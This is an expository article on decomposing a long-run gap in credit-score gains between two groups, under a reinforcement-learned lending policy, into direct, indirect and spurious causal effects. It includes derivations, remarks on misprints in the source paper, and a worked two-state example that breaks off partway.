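# Splitting a long-run gap between groups under a learned decision policy into direct, indirect and spurious parts

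## Repeated decisions, group gaps and causal models

A causal decomposition of a long-run gap is a way to explain why one group of people ends up better off than another after a computer program has repeatedly made decisions about both. The program is trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software improves its choices by trial, using the rewards that follow them. It learns a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each decision for a person in a given state and group. In the usual example, a bank's policy approves or refuses loans to the same people year after year. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and the new score affects the next application.

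Suppose that after ten years one group's scores have risen further than another's. The approvals themselves may have caused this, if loans help that group's members more or if the group gets more of them. Earlier approvals may have moved the group into positions from which scores tend to rise anyway. Or the economy may have favoured the group, and would have done so even if the bank had never lent. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, split the gap into roughly these three parts. They rely on two older tools, the Markov decision process, which describes repeated decisions, and the structural causal model, which defines precisely what it means for a policy to cause something.

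### Why one round is not enough

Early research on fair machine learning mostly judged a policy on one fixed set of applicants. Two common tests are demographic parity and equality of opportunity. In lending, a bank meets the first if it approves both groups at the same rate, and the second if it approves them at the same rate among people who would repay. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed that either rule can lower the disadvantaged group's average credit score after one round of lending, even where a bank that only maximised profit would have raised it. In the paper's simulation on American credit scores from 2003, a repaid loan added 75 points and a default subtracted 150. Demographic parity lowered the average score of black applicants when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when it cost ten times what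 a repaid loan earned.

The result follows from the expected gains and losses. An applicant who repays with probability *p* can expect a score change of 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at *p* = 0.8, so without a fairness requirement it stops lending well before its loans would lower applicants' expected scores. Requiring it to approve both groups at the same rate can make it lend to people in the poorer group whose chance of repaying is below two thirds. If a default loses the bank ten times as much as a repaid loan earns, it breaks even only at about 0.91 and lends less to both groups, so the approval rate it has to equalise is lower.

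Later work extended the question to many rounds and found more hopeful answers. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, use the term "investment candidates" for applicants whose chance of repaying lies between two thirds and 0.8. A loan to them loses the bank money on average but improves their scores. In a single round, closing the gap between two groups' average scores can cost the lender nearly all its profit, even when the groups start out almost alike. Jabbari and Wang prove that, over many rounds, simple policies that invest in such applicants can close the gap at a low cost. The outcome also depends on what the lender equalises. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, trained simulated lenders under different fairness rules. A lender trained for equality of opportunity met its target early and then behaved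 like one trained only for profit, whereas a lender that paid a penalty for the difference in the groups' wealth closed that difference and kept two thirds of the maximum profit. Both papers use stylised models of borrowers, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the results are good reason to measure what happens to people over time as well as who gets approved.

### Lending as a Markov decision process

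A Markov decision process describes repeated decisions. In round *t* a person has a *state* $x_t$, the current standing that decisions can change, such as a credit level from 1 to 10. The bank makes a *decision* $d_t$, either $d^1$ (approve) or $d^0$ (refuse), and the policy $\pi(d \mid x, s)$ gives the probability of each. The *transition probability* $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, d_t, s)$ is the chance that the person's next state is $x_{t+1}$. After each decision the bank receives a reward, normally its profit on the loan.

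The letter *s* stands for a person's group. Lear and Zhang use an advantaged group $s^+$ and a disadvantaged group $s^-$, which may differ in three ways. Members of $s^-$ may start at lower credit levels. They may also have different transitions, for instance because less secure wages make them default more often on the same loan at the same credit level. Finally, the policy may treat the groups differently, approving a level-5 applicant from one group more readily than a level-5 applicant from the other.

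A Markov model assumes that once the present state, the decision and the group are fixed, earlier history makes no difference to what comes next. If a default five years ago still affects a person's prospects, the state has to include it. Lear and Zhang allow for this by letting the state include several features. A harder problem arises when people respond to the policy as a whole. For example, Palit and colleagues describe a group that is constantly refused and gradually stops applying, as women did in their simulation under equality of opportunity. They argue that adding each person's inclination to apply to the state does not fix the model, because nobody observes that inclination and a group that no longer applies generates no data. Lear and Zhang use an ordinary Markov process, in which the transition probabilities stay the same whatever policy the bank adopts.

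Tracking how people fare over time requires a number for each change of state. Lear and Zhang call this number the *qualification gain*, $g^s(x, x')$. It measures how much the standing of a person in group *s* improves or worsens when they move from state $x$ to state $x'$. The only condition they place on its form is that gains add up along the way, so the gain from level 3 to level 5 must equal the gain from 3 to 4 plus the gain from 4 to 5. Every permissible gain is therefore a score for the new state minus a score for the old one, and a person's total gain depends only on their first and last states.

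The choice of scores still matters. In their experiments, Lear and Zhang score a move between two credit levels by the difference between the levels' cubes, because they think progress is harder near the top and should count for more. Before rescaling, a step from level 2 to level 3 is worth 19 and a step from 8 to 9 is worth 217. A group whose members are mostly at high levels will therefore show large gains and losses on this measure, even if they move no more often than anyone else.

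The *value function* is the total gain that a person starting from state $x$ can expect over *T* rounds of a policy:

$$V_{\pi,s}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g^s(x_t, x_{t+1}) \;\middle|\; x_1 = x\right]$$

It obeys a recursive rule, the Bellman equation, which breaks the total into the next step and everything after it:

$$V_{\pi,s}(x) = \sum_{d} \pi(d \mid x, s) \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, d, s)\,\bigl(g^s(x, x') + V_{\pi,s}(x')\bigr)$$

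Strictly, with a fixed number of rounds the value on the right covers one round fewer than the value on the left; Lear and Zhang leave that index out. Take an applicant at level 5, and let one level count as one unit of gain. The policy approves with probability 0.5. A borrower at this level repays with probability 0.8 and moves up a level, or defaults and moves down one, while a refused applicant stays put. The expected gain in this round is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3. The applicant then stands at level 6 with probability 0.4, at level 5 with probability 0.5 and at level 4 with probability 0.1, so the full value is

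$$0.3 + 0.4\,V(6) + 0.5\,V(5) + 0.1\,V(4).$$

The approval affects this sum through both the 0.3 and the probabilities of the applicant's next state. Separating these two contributions gives the direct and indirect parts of the gap.

Other measures of long-run fairness apply the same method to a different quantity. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes return parity, which holds when the expected total reward is about equal for the two groups. A value function built on qualification gain instead tracks how people's own qualifications change.

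### Causal models and interventions

A bank's records show what happened under the policy it used, which may differ greatly from what would happen under another policy. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives a small medical example. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment 1 to the rest, and old age makes recovery less likely. For one value of the example's free parameter, no patient on treatment 0 recovers, while 37.5 per cent of those on treatment 1 do. Yet 40 per cent of all patients would recover if everyone received treatment 0, against 30 per cent if everyone received treatment 1. The records reverse the true ranking because the patients who receive treatment 0 are older. A bank that offers one kind of loan mainly to applicants in financial trouble could misjudge that loan in the same way.

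Structural causal models separate the two questions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model by four components: background variables determined outside the model, variables of interest determined inside it, a function that sets each inside variable from its causes, and a probability distribution over the background variables. In lending, the background variables include illness, job loss and luck. One function sets a person's starting credit level from their group and luck. Another sets the decision from the credit level and group, and a third sets the next credit level from the current level, decision, group and luck.

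In the causal graph of these functions, an arrow runs from each variable to every variable whose function uses it. Arrows run from this year's credit level to the decision, and from both of these to next year's level. Arrows may also run from group membership to any of these three. Lear and Zhang draw the state and the decision together as an intermediate point, with one arrow to that round's qualification gain and another to the next state. A two-headed arrow marks a hidden common cause. The graph would need one if loan officers knew something about applicants' jobs that affected both approval and repayment but was not in the records.

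An intervention changes the model by replacing one or more of its functions. A *hard intervention* replaces a function with a constant. If the bank approves every applicant this year regardless of credit level, written $do(d_t = d^1)$, the decision no longer depends on anything, and all arrows into it disappear. A *soft intervention* substitutes a different rule, which may still depend on other variables. The decision keeps its arrow from the credit level, but the bank now follows a new policy, which Lear and Zhang write as $do(\pi)$. They draw on Correa and Bareinboim's *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, which studies interventions that depend on circumstances or on chance, and a lending policy usually depends on both.

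These tools let us sort quantities into three kinds, which Bareinboim and colleagues associate with seeing, doing and imagining. An observed quantity describes existing records. One example is the average change in credit level among level-5 applicants whom the bank approved last year. An interventional quantity describes what an action would bring about, such as the average change if the bank approved every level-5 applicant. A counterfactual quantity describes what would have happened in a particular case if the bank had acted differently. For example, if the bank refused a level-5 applicant last year who has since fallen to level 4, we can ask what level that person would be at now had the bank approved them. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data of one kind can almost never answer questions of a higher kind without further assumptions. Even a bank with perfect records of its past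 lending therefore has to make causal assumptions before it can predict the effects of a new policy.

### The gain gap

Lear and Zhang's measure of long-run unfairness compares the two groups under the same policy. It is the *gain gap*, the difference between them in expected total qualification gain:

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[V_{do(\pi, s^+)}(x_1)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V_{do(\pi, s^-)}(x_1)\right]$$

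Each value function is the one from the Bellman equation, interpreted as the result of two interventions: a soft one that installs the policy and a hard one that sets the group. The averages are taken over starting states. If members of $s^+$ gain 1.5 levels on average over the period and members of $s^-$ gain 0.9, then *C* is 0.6. Lear and Zhang say that the policy has qualification gain parity when *C* is zero.

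Setting a person's group is stranger than setting a loan decision, and other decompositions rely on it much more heavily. Here Lear and Zhang assume that no hidden factor influences both group membership and credit standing. Setting the group to $s^-$ then gives the same probabilities as looking at the people who belong to $s^-$, and *C* becomes the difference there would be between the two groups if the bank ran the policy on both. *C* is still an interventional quantity because the bank may never have run that policy.

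Because *C* is only a difference, it does not measure how well either group is doing, and it is zero if both groups lose two levels. It also leaves out the lender's profit. Lear and Zhang track profit in a second value function, based on the bank's reward, and train their policies to earn profit subject to a penalty that grows with the square of *C*. There is good reason to measure the lender's results and the group gap separately. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, found that a fairer policy can, under certain conditions, reduce the lender's loss once lending has changed the population. But when that loss counts wrong predictions, the improvement can come from borrowers becoming less qualified, presumably because clearly poor risks are easy to reject correctly.

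The basic form of *C* also leaves out the groups' unequal starting points. If $s^+$ starts at an average of level 7 and $s^-$ at level 5, and each gains one level, *C* is zero even though the groups finish at 8 and 6, still two levels apart. The starting levels can affect *C*, since people at different levels face different prospects, but *C* does not count the initial two-level lead itself. To include it, Lear and Zhang add an imaginary round before the first, in which both groups have the same distribution of states, and treat the move from there to the real starting states as a further gain or loss. If gains count alike for both groups, the enlarged *C* equals the difference in standing at the end of the process, which is two levels in this example.

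## How the three parts are defined and derived

To find what produced a gain gap, such as a bank's gap of 0.6 levels, Lear and Zhang take one group at a time and compare its expected gain under three processes: the learned policy, a policy that never lends, and a hypothetical mixture of the two. The differences between these values divide the group's gain into parts. Subtracting one group's parts from the other's then divides the gap.

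### Three processes

Two quantities that describe a single round keep the equations short. The *untreated gain* is what a person in state $x$ can expect from the round if the bank refuses them:

$$u_s(x) = \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, d^0, s)\, g^s(x, x')$$

The *benefit* is the extra gain they can expect if the bank approves them instead:

$$\Delta(x, s) = \sum_{x'} \bigl(P(x' \mid x, d^1, s) - P(x' \mid x, d^0, s)\bigr)\, g^s(x, x')$$

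A refused person's expected gain is therefore $u_s(x)$, and an approved person's is $u_s(x) + \Delta(x,s)$. If the policy approves with probability $\pi(d^1 \mid x, s)$, the expected gain is $u_s(x) + \pi(d^1 \mid x, s)\,\Delta(x, s)$.

Let $V^n$ stand for the expected total gain with $n$ rounds left, so that $V^0 = 0$. Let $P_{\pi,s}(x' \mid x)$ stand for the chance of moving from $x$ to $x'$ when the bank follows the learned policy, averaged over its two possible decisions. The Bellman equation for the learned policy is then

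$$V^n_{\pi,s}(x) = u_s(x) + \pi(d^1 \mid x, s)\,\Delta(x, s) + \sum_{x'} P_{\pi,s}(x' \mid x)\, V^{n-1}_{\pi,s}(x').$$

The second process follows the *reference policy* $\pi_0$, which refuses everyone in every round:

$$V^n_{\pi_0,s}(x) = u_s(x) + \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, d^0, s)\, V^{n-1}_{\pi_0,s}(x').$$

A world in which the bank always refuses differs slightly from a world without the bank, because the probabilities after $d^0$ include the effects of refusal itself. For example, if a failed application lowers a credit score, the reference value includes that harm.

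The third process is the *hybrid policy*, which Lear and Zhang write as $\pi^{PS}$. People move between states as they would under the learned policy, while each round's gain counts as if the bank had refused them:

$$V^n_{PS,s}(x) = u_s(x) + \sum_{x'} P_{\pi,s}(x' \mid x)\, V^{n-1}_{PS,s}(x').$$

The learned and hybrid equations differ only in the current round's gain, and the hybrid and reference equations differ only in how people move between states.

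No bank could run the hybrid as a single policy, because it might have to refuse an applicant when calculating this round's gain and approve the same applicant when determining the next state. It could still measure each part of the hybrid value separately. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already used the same kind of hybrid in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis* to study phone notifications meant to improve people's mood. To separate the immediate and delayed effects of a notification policy at step *t*, they consider a process that follows the policy through step *t* − 1 and switches to a control policy at *t*. They compare two policies in one population, without groups, and average over an unlimited number of steps.

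A bank could measure the hybrid value in an experiment with one randomly chosen set of applicants for each round. With the set for round 4, it would run the learned policy for three rounds, refuse everyone in the fourth, and record only the fourth round's gain. The average gains from all the sets add up to the hybrid value. The hybrid value is therefore an interventional quantity, although its description sounds counterfactual.

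### Where the hybrid comes from

The idea of combining two regimes predates work on fairness in reinforcement learning. Robins and Greenland used it in 1992, and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gave it a general form. In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the pain also affects the disease. An experimenter can measure a direct effect of the drug by fixing everyone's aspirin intake. The indirect effect is harder to measure because the drug still acts directly, whatever else the experimenter fixes. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if they had been on the drug.

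The hybrid policy is constructed the same way, with the current loan in place of the drug and the applicant's state in place of the aspirin. Lending has an advantage over medicine because a bank makes its decisions one after another, so by the time it refuses the current loan, the earlier loans have already brought the applicant to the state in question. In medicine, nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment.

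Lear and Zhang cite Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, for the general technique, which is to choose the arrows in a causal graph along which an effect may travel. Along every other arrow, each variable passes on the value it would have had under the reference. Avin and colleagues also proved that some of these effects cannot be determined even with every possible experiment. In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Suppose someone wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients received antibiotics as though they had never taken AZT. The calculation needs the same patient's pneumonia status with AZT, because pneumonia itself affects survival, and without AZT, because that determines the antibiotics. No experiment shows how the two are related in one person. Such a variable is usually called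 a recanting witness, and *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) describes how it arises when treatments repeat.

The hybrid avoids this problem because Lear and Zhang need only its expected total. It does use two versions of a person's next credit level, the after-refusal version in this round's gain and the learned-policy version in all later rounds. But the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so one can work out each round's expected gain separately, and no single round's gain involves two versions of the same credit level. The problem would return for questions about the spread of the totals. For example, the share of people whose hybrid total falls below zero depends on how the two versions vary together within one person.

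### From one group's value to the gap

With all *T* rounds ahead, and leaving out the superscript, one group's value is

$$V_{\pi,s}(x) = \underbrace{V_{\pi,s}(x) - V_{PS,s}(x)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{V_{PS,s}(x) - V_{\pi_0,s}(x)}_{\text{delayed}} + \underbrace{V_{\pi_0,s}(x)}_{\text{spurious}}.$$

The right-hand side adds and subtracts the hybrid and reference values, so the equation would hold for any two quantities. Its meaning comes entirely from the choice of the hybrid and reference processes.

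The last step is to average each part over a group's own starting states and subtract the result for $s^-$ from the result for $s^+$:

$$\mathrm{DPE} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_{\pi,s^+}(x_1) - V_{PS,s^+}(x_1)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_{\pi,s^-}(x_1) - V_{PS,s^-}(x_1)\bigr]$$

$$\mathrm{IPE} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_{PS,s^+}(x_1) - V_{\pi_0,s^+}(x_1)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_{PS,s^-}(x_1) - V_{\pi_0,s^-}(x_1)\bigr]$$

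$$\mathrm{SPE} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_{\pi_0,s^+}(x_1)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_{\pi_0,s^-}(x_1)\bigr]$$

These are the *direct policy effect*, the *indirect policy effect* and the *spurious policy effect*. The hybrid and reference terms cancel when we add the three lines, which leaves $C = \mathrm{DPE} + \mathrm{IPE} + \mathrm{SPE}$.

The formulas in the paper differ from these because of a misprint. In the second half of both DPE and IPE, the hybrid term has $s^+$ where it needs $s^-$. If both groups have the same distribution of starting states, the printed hybrid terms cancel within each formula, so DPE equals all of *C* and IPE equals minus SPE. If the starting states differ, the terms don't fully cancel, and the errors in DPE and IPE are less obvious. The three printed parts still add up to *C* in both cases, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake. Lear and Zhang clearly intend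 $s^-$, since they say they carry out the split for each group separately, and their later formula for DPE has the correct group in each term.

The name DPE can mislead, because it refers to a direct effect of the *policy*, while discussions of discrimination usually concern a direct effect of the *group*. Pearl, for instance, quotes a court that asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. A bank that never looks at an applicant's group could pass that test and still have a large DPE, because the groups may benefit differently from loans or pass through different states.

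"Spurious" is also used unusually here. In Zhang and Bareinboim's 2018 split, as set out in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), a spurious difference is one that would remain between two groups even if everyone's protected attribute had the same value. SPE compares what happens when an intervention sets the group to $s^+$ or to $s^-$, with no lending in either case. It is therefore an effect of group membership, and is "spurious" only in that the learned policy did not cause it.

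In the version of *C* that counts the groups' initial lead, SPE also includes the effect of an unequal start. The bank makes no decision in the imaginary first round, so if all three processes begin with that round, its gain cancels out of DPE and IPE but remains in SPE.

### The parts as sums over states

Lear and Zhang's Proposition 1 rewrites the direct and delayed parts in terms of the states people pass through. Let $\rho_k^{\pi,s}(x \to x')$ be the probability that a person who starts in $x$ is in $x'$ after $k$ rounds of the policy. Adding these probabilities over all the rounds gives the *state visits*:

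$$\eta^{\pi,s}(x \to x') = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \rho_k^{\pi,s}(x \to x').$$

The main text of the paper calls this quantity a probability, but the appendix defines it as a sum of this kind, and the sum can exceed one. It is the expected number of rounds that the person begins in $x'$. Over all states the visits add up to *T*, because a person begins every round in some state. (The appendix lets the sum run on for ever, in which case the total would be infinite. With a fixed number of rounds it has to stop at $T-1$.)

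With its state indices corrected, the proposition reads:

$$V_{\pi,s}(x) - V_{PS,s}(x) = \sum_{x'} \eta^{\pi,s}(x \to x')\, \pi(d^1 \mid x', s)\, \Delta(x', s)$$

$$V_{PS,s}(x) - V_{\pi_0,s}(x) = \sum_{x'} \bigl(\eta^{\pi,s}(x \to x') - \eta^{\pi_0,s}(x \to x')\bigr)\, u_s(x')$$

The direct part is the chance of a loan in each state times the benefit of a loan there, summed over the states a person visits under the learned policy. The delayed part depends on how the learned policy changes the number of visits to each state, with each state weighted by what a refused person gains there.

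To prove the first formula, subtract the hybrid's Bellman equation from that of the learned policy. The untreated gains cancel. Writing $D^n$ for the difference between the two values, we have

$$D^n(x) = \pi(d^1 \mid x, s)\,\Delta(x, s) + \sum_{x'} P_{\pi,s}(x' \mid x)\, D^{n-1}(x').$$

The same equation holds for $D^{n-1}$, so we can substitute it into the right-hand side, then do the same for $D^{n-2}$, and so on until no rounds are left. Each substitution adds the next round's treatment probability times benefit for each state, weighted by the probability of being in that state then. After *T* rounds, the weights on each state add up to $\eta^{\pi,s}(x \to x')$, which proves the first formula.

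The second formula follows from applying the same substitution separately to the hybrid and reference equations. The only gain in either equation is $u_s$, so the hybrid value is the sum of $\eta^{\pi,s}(x \to x')\,u_s(x')$ over all states $x'$. The reference value is the same sum with $\eta^{\pi_0,s}$ in place of $\eta^{\pi,s}$. Subtracting the second sum from the first completes the proof.

The printed proposition has $x$, the starting state, in several places where it needs $x'$, the state a person has reached. Read literally, the first formula would evaluate every later loan using the approval rate and benefit at the borrower's starting level. The second would always give zero, because it would multiply the starting state's untreated gain by the difference between two visit totals that both equal *T*. The proof in the paper's appendix has the correct index for the direct part and leaves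 the delayed part to the reader.

Averaging the first formula over starting states gives a useful expression for DPE. If $\bar\eta^{\pi}_{s}(x)$ is the average number of visits that members of group *s* make to state $x$, then

$$\mathrm{DPE} = \sum_{x} \bar\eta^{\pi}_{s^+}(x)\,\pi(d^1 \mid x, s^+)\,\Delta(x, s^+) - \sum_{x} \bar\eta^{\pi}_{s^-}(x)\,\pi(d^1 \mid x, s^-)\,\Delta(x, s^-).$$

Lear and Zhang write these sums as averages over the states a policy visits. Because the weights in an average add up to one, multiplying the average by *T* gives the total over the whole period. The expression also shows how a policy that gives equal chances for equal benefit, the rule they call benefit fairness, can have a DPE above or below zero, because the groups may still differ in how often they visit each state.

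### What counts as direct and what as delayed

Lear and Zhang do not note that, by the proposition, IPE is zero whenever the untreated gain is the same in every state, even if the policy moves people a long way. If $u_s(x)$ equals a constant $c$ for every $x$, the hybrid and reference values are both $cT$. The constant may differ between the groups. In the simplest lending model, refused applicants stay in the same state, so the untreated gain is zero everywhere. IPE and SPE are therefore zero, and DPE is the entire gap.

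The same reasoning applies to the simulated credit market in which Lear and Zhang test their method. A refused applicant's credit level there still drifts by $\delta$, which is −1, 0 or 1, with the same probabilities at every level. If each level counted as one unit of gain, the untreated gain would be the same at every level, except perhaps at the ends of the scale, and IPE would be zero or close to it. But the paper scores levels by their cubes. Before rescaling, the untreated gain is

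$$u(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(x+\delta)^3 - x^3\bigr] = 3x^2\,\mathbb{E}[\delta] + 3x\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] + \mathbb{E}[\delta^3].$$

Even when upward and downward drift are equally likely, this leaves an expected gain of $3x\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]$, which grows with the level. IPE in these simulations therefore comes largely from the choice of scale, and a different scale would give a different IPE for the same borrowers and loans.

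The second consequence is that the direct part includes benefits from loans that earlier loans helped to bring about. Suppose a first loan lifts a borrower from level 5 to level 6, where the bank approves more applications, and the borrower then gets a second loan and gains from it. The second loan's benefit counts in the direct part, as treatment probability times benefit at level 6. Lear and Zhang write that the direct part leaves out the policy's delayed impact because the sequence of states stays the same when they compare the learned policy with the hybrid. But the learned policy produced that sequence, so the direct part still depends on the environment.

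What, then, does the delayed part contain? Another way of writing it gives the answer. If we subtract the reference equation from the hybrid equation before substituting, and then substitute round by round, we obtain

$$V_{PS,s}(x) - V_{\pi_0,s}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \sum_{x'} \rho_k^{\pi,s}(x \to x')\, \pi(d^1 \mid x', s) \sum_{x''} \bigl(P(x'' \mid x', d^1, s) - P(x'' \mid x', d^0, s)\bigr)\, V^{T-k-1}_{\pi_0,s}(x'').$$

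Each loan changes the borrower's chances of reaching each next state $x''$, and the formula assigns that state the gain the borrower would get from there if the bank never lent to them again. The delayed part of a loan is therefore its effect on what the borrower would gain without further loans. Anything that later loans add belongs to the direct part of the rounds in which the bank makes them. A loan in the final round has no delayed part because no rounds remain.

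This is narrower than what most people would call an indirect effect. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) summarise the distinction as being between the influence of each round's decisions and that of earlier decisions that led to the current state. By that description, the second loan's benefit is at least partly indirect, because an earlier decision brought the borrower to level 6, but the formula counts all of it in DPE.

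A different hybrid would move this shared contribution to the other side. In the mirror image of Lear and Zhang's process, people would move as if the bank never lent, and each round's gain would count as if the learned policy made the decision. The direct part would then use the reference policy's visits, and the delayed part would include the benefits of later loans. The amount that changes sides is

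$$\sum_{x'} \bigl(\eta^{\pi,s}(x \to x') - \eta^{\pi_0,s}(x \to x')\bigr)\,\pi(d^1 \mid x', s)\,\Delta(x', s),$$

which is large when the policy takes people to states where loans are more likely or do more good. The choice also exists for a single treatment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the indirect effect with the treatment switched on, and remarks that one could equally define it with the treatment switched off. Lear and Zhang's delayed part corresponds to the second version, which is also Pearl's. Their direct part is not the counterpart of Pearl's natural direct effect, however, because he holds the intermediate variables at their reference values and they let the states follow the learned policy.

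The parts add up to the same total in either order, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one. In Lear and Zhang's order, DPE describes loans to people in the states they actually reach under the policy, which suits a bank that wants to know where its loans help people. The mirror order suits a bank that wants to know how much of the gap comes from loans leading to further loans.

### Why additive gains complicate the hybrid

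The condition on the gain function also affects how to read the parts. It requires $g^s(x, y) + g^s(y, z) = g^s(x, z)$, which mathematicians call Sincov's equation. Sahoo (2009), in *Stability of A Sincov Type Functional Equation*, dates Sincov's study of it to 1903 and notes that Moritz Cantor and Gottlob Frege had treated it earlier. Its solutions are the differences of scores already described. If a state's score is the gain from some fixed base state $a$, so that $q_s(x) = g^s(a, x)$, additivity gives

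$$g^s(x, x') = q_s(x') - q_s(x).$$

Losing a level must count as a loss equal in size to the gain from reaching it, because Lear and Zhang state that the gains along any path add up to the gain from its first state to its last. They also state the condition for intermediate states "between" the first and the last. If that meant only levels on the way straight up or straight down, the condition alone would let a bank count a fall from level 5 to level 4 as twice the size of a rise from 4 to 5. A person who rose and fell back would then show a net loss despite ending where they began.

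Only the first and last states matter to a person's total gain, because every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} g^s(x_t, x_{t+1}) = q_s(x_{T+1}) - q_s(x_1).$$

This cancellation, known as telescoping, works for both the learned policy and the reference policy. The difference between their values is the difference between the average final scores they lead to.

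In the hybrid it fails. Each gain there runs from the current state $x_t$ to the state $\tilde{x}_{t+1}$ that a refusal would have led to, while the next gain starts from $x_{t+1}$, the state the person reaches under the learned policy. The total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(q_s(\tilde{x}_{t+1}) - q_s(x_t)\bigr),$$

and its intermediate scores do not cancel unless the two next states happen to have the same score. The hybrid value is therefore nobody's change in standing, and it can exceed the whole length of the scale. Imagine a borrower at level 2 of 10 who would climb one level a year if refused, but whom a yearly loan keeps at level 2. Over 20 years the learned policy gives a gain of 0 and the reference policy a gain of 8. The hybrid credits the borrower with the missed climb every year and reaches 20. The direct part is then −20 and the delayed part +12, on a scale where nobody can move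 more than nine levels.

A positive delayed part of this kind arises because the loans kept the borrower in a state from which untreated people rise, not because the loans eventually helped. For the same reason, DPE and IPE can be large and opposite in sign even when their sum is modest. Their sum is the policy's whole contribution to the gap, and it depends only on where people start and where they would finish with and without lending. Dividing it into DPE and IPE requires knowing which states people pass through in between.

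## A worked lending example and how the choice of reference changes it

A bank that makes two decisions about each applicant, in a world with only two credit states, gives an example small enough to work by hand. Everyone starts in the state Low. Moving from Low to High counts as a gain of 1, moving from High to Low as a gain of −1, and staying put as 0. Group A is the advantaged group and group B the disadvantaged one. Their chances of moving in one round are:

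| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low to High, refused | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Low to High, with a loan | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| High to Low, refused | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| High to Low, with a loan | 0 | 0.1 |

The learned policy ignores group membership. It lends with probability 0.5 to anyone in Low and with probability 1 to anyone in High.

### The three values

The table gives the untreated gain and the benefit. In Low, a member of A can expect 0.1 if refused and 0.5 with a loan, so the benefit is 0.4. In High, a member of B can expect −0.5 if refused and −0.1 with a loan, so the benefit is again 0.4. The learned policy breaks benefit fairness because it lends to the first person half the time and to the second every time, though both get the same benefit. A's expected gain in Low under this policy is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

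| | A, Low | A, High | B, Low | B, High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated gain | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Benefit | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Gain under the learned policy | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

People in Low can only move up, so the first-round gain is also the share of people who reach High. Under the learned policy, 0.3 of A and 0.2 of B begin the second round in High. If the bank refuses everyone, 0.1 of each group does.

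Each value is the first round's gain plus the second round's gain, averaged over the states people are in by then. For group A:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{learned:}\quad & 0.3 + 0.7(0.3) + 0.3(0) = 0.51\\
\text{hybrid:}\quad & 0.1 + 0.7(0.1) + 0.3(-0.1) = 0.14\\
\text{reference:}\quad & 0.1 + 0.9(0.1) + 0.1(-0.1) = 0.18
\end{aligned}$$

For group B:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{learned:}\quad & 0.2 + 0.8(0.2) + 0.2(-0.1) = 0.34\\
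\text{hybrid:}\quad & 0.1 + 0.8(0.1) + 0.2(-0.5) = 0.08\\
\text{reference:}\quad & 0.1 + 0.9(0.1) + 0.1(-0.5) = 0.14
\end{aligned}$$

Everyone starts in Low, so a person's total gain is 1 if they finish in High and 0 if they finish in Low. The learned and reference values must therefore equal the share of people who finish in High, which gives an easy way to check them. For A under the learned policy, 0.3 reach High in the first round and all of them stay, and 0.3 of the remaining 0.7 reach it in the second, which again gives 0.51. The hybrid values are not shares of this kind, because nobody goes through the hybrid process.

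Subtracting gives the parts:

| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (learned minus hybrid) | 0.37 | 0.26 | DPE = 0.11 |
| Delayed (hybrid minus reference) | −0.04 | −0.06 | IPE = 0.02 |
| Spurious (reference) | 0.18 | 0.14 | SPE = 0.04 |
| Total | 0.51 | 0.34 | *C* = 0.17 |

The direct part accounts for most of the gap, mainly because a loan helps A's members climb out of Low more than it helps B's. SPE comes entirely from the second round. Without loans, a tenth of each group reaches High, but those in B then fall back with probability 0.5, compared with 0.1 for those in A.

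IPE is positive even though the delayed part is negative in both groups. Loans move people into High, where a refused person can only move down. The policy puts an extra 0.2 of A in High, and each of them can expect 0.2 less from a refusal there than from a refusal in Low. It puts only an extra 0.1 of B there, but each of those can expect 0.6 less. The delayed part is therefore −0.04 for A and −0.06 for B, and the IPE is 0.02 in A's favour because B's loss is larger. A reader who saw only this difference might wrongly conclude that A had a delayed gain.

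### Switching in the other order

In the mirror order, the intermediate values combine the learned policy's gains with the reference policy's movements:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & 0.3 + 0.9(0.3) + 0.1(0) = 0.57\\
\text{B:}\quad & 0.2 + 0.9(0.2) + 0.1(-0.1) = 0.37
\end{aligned}$$

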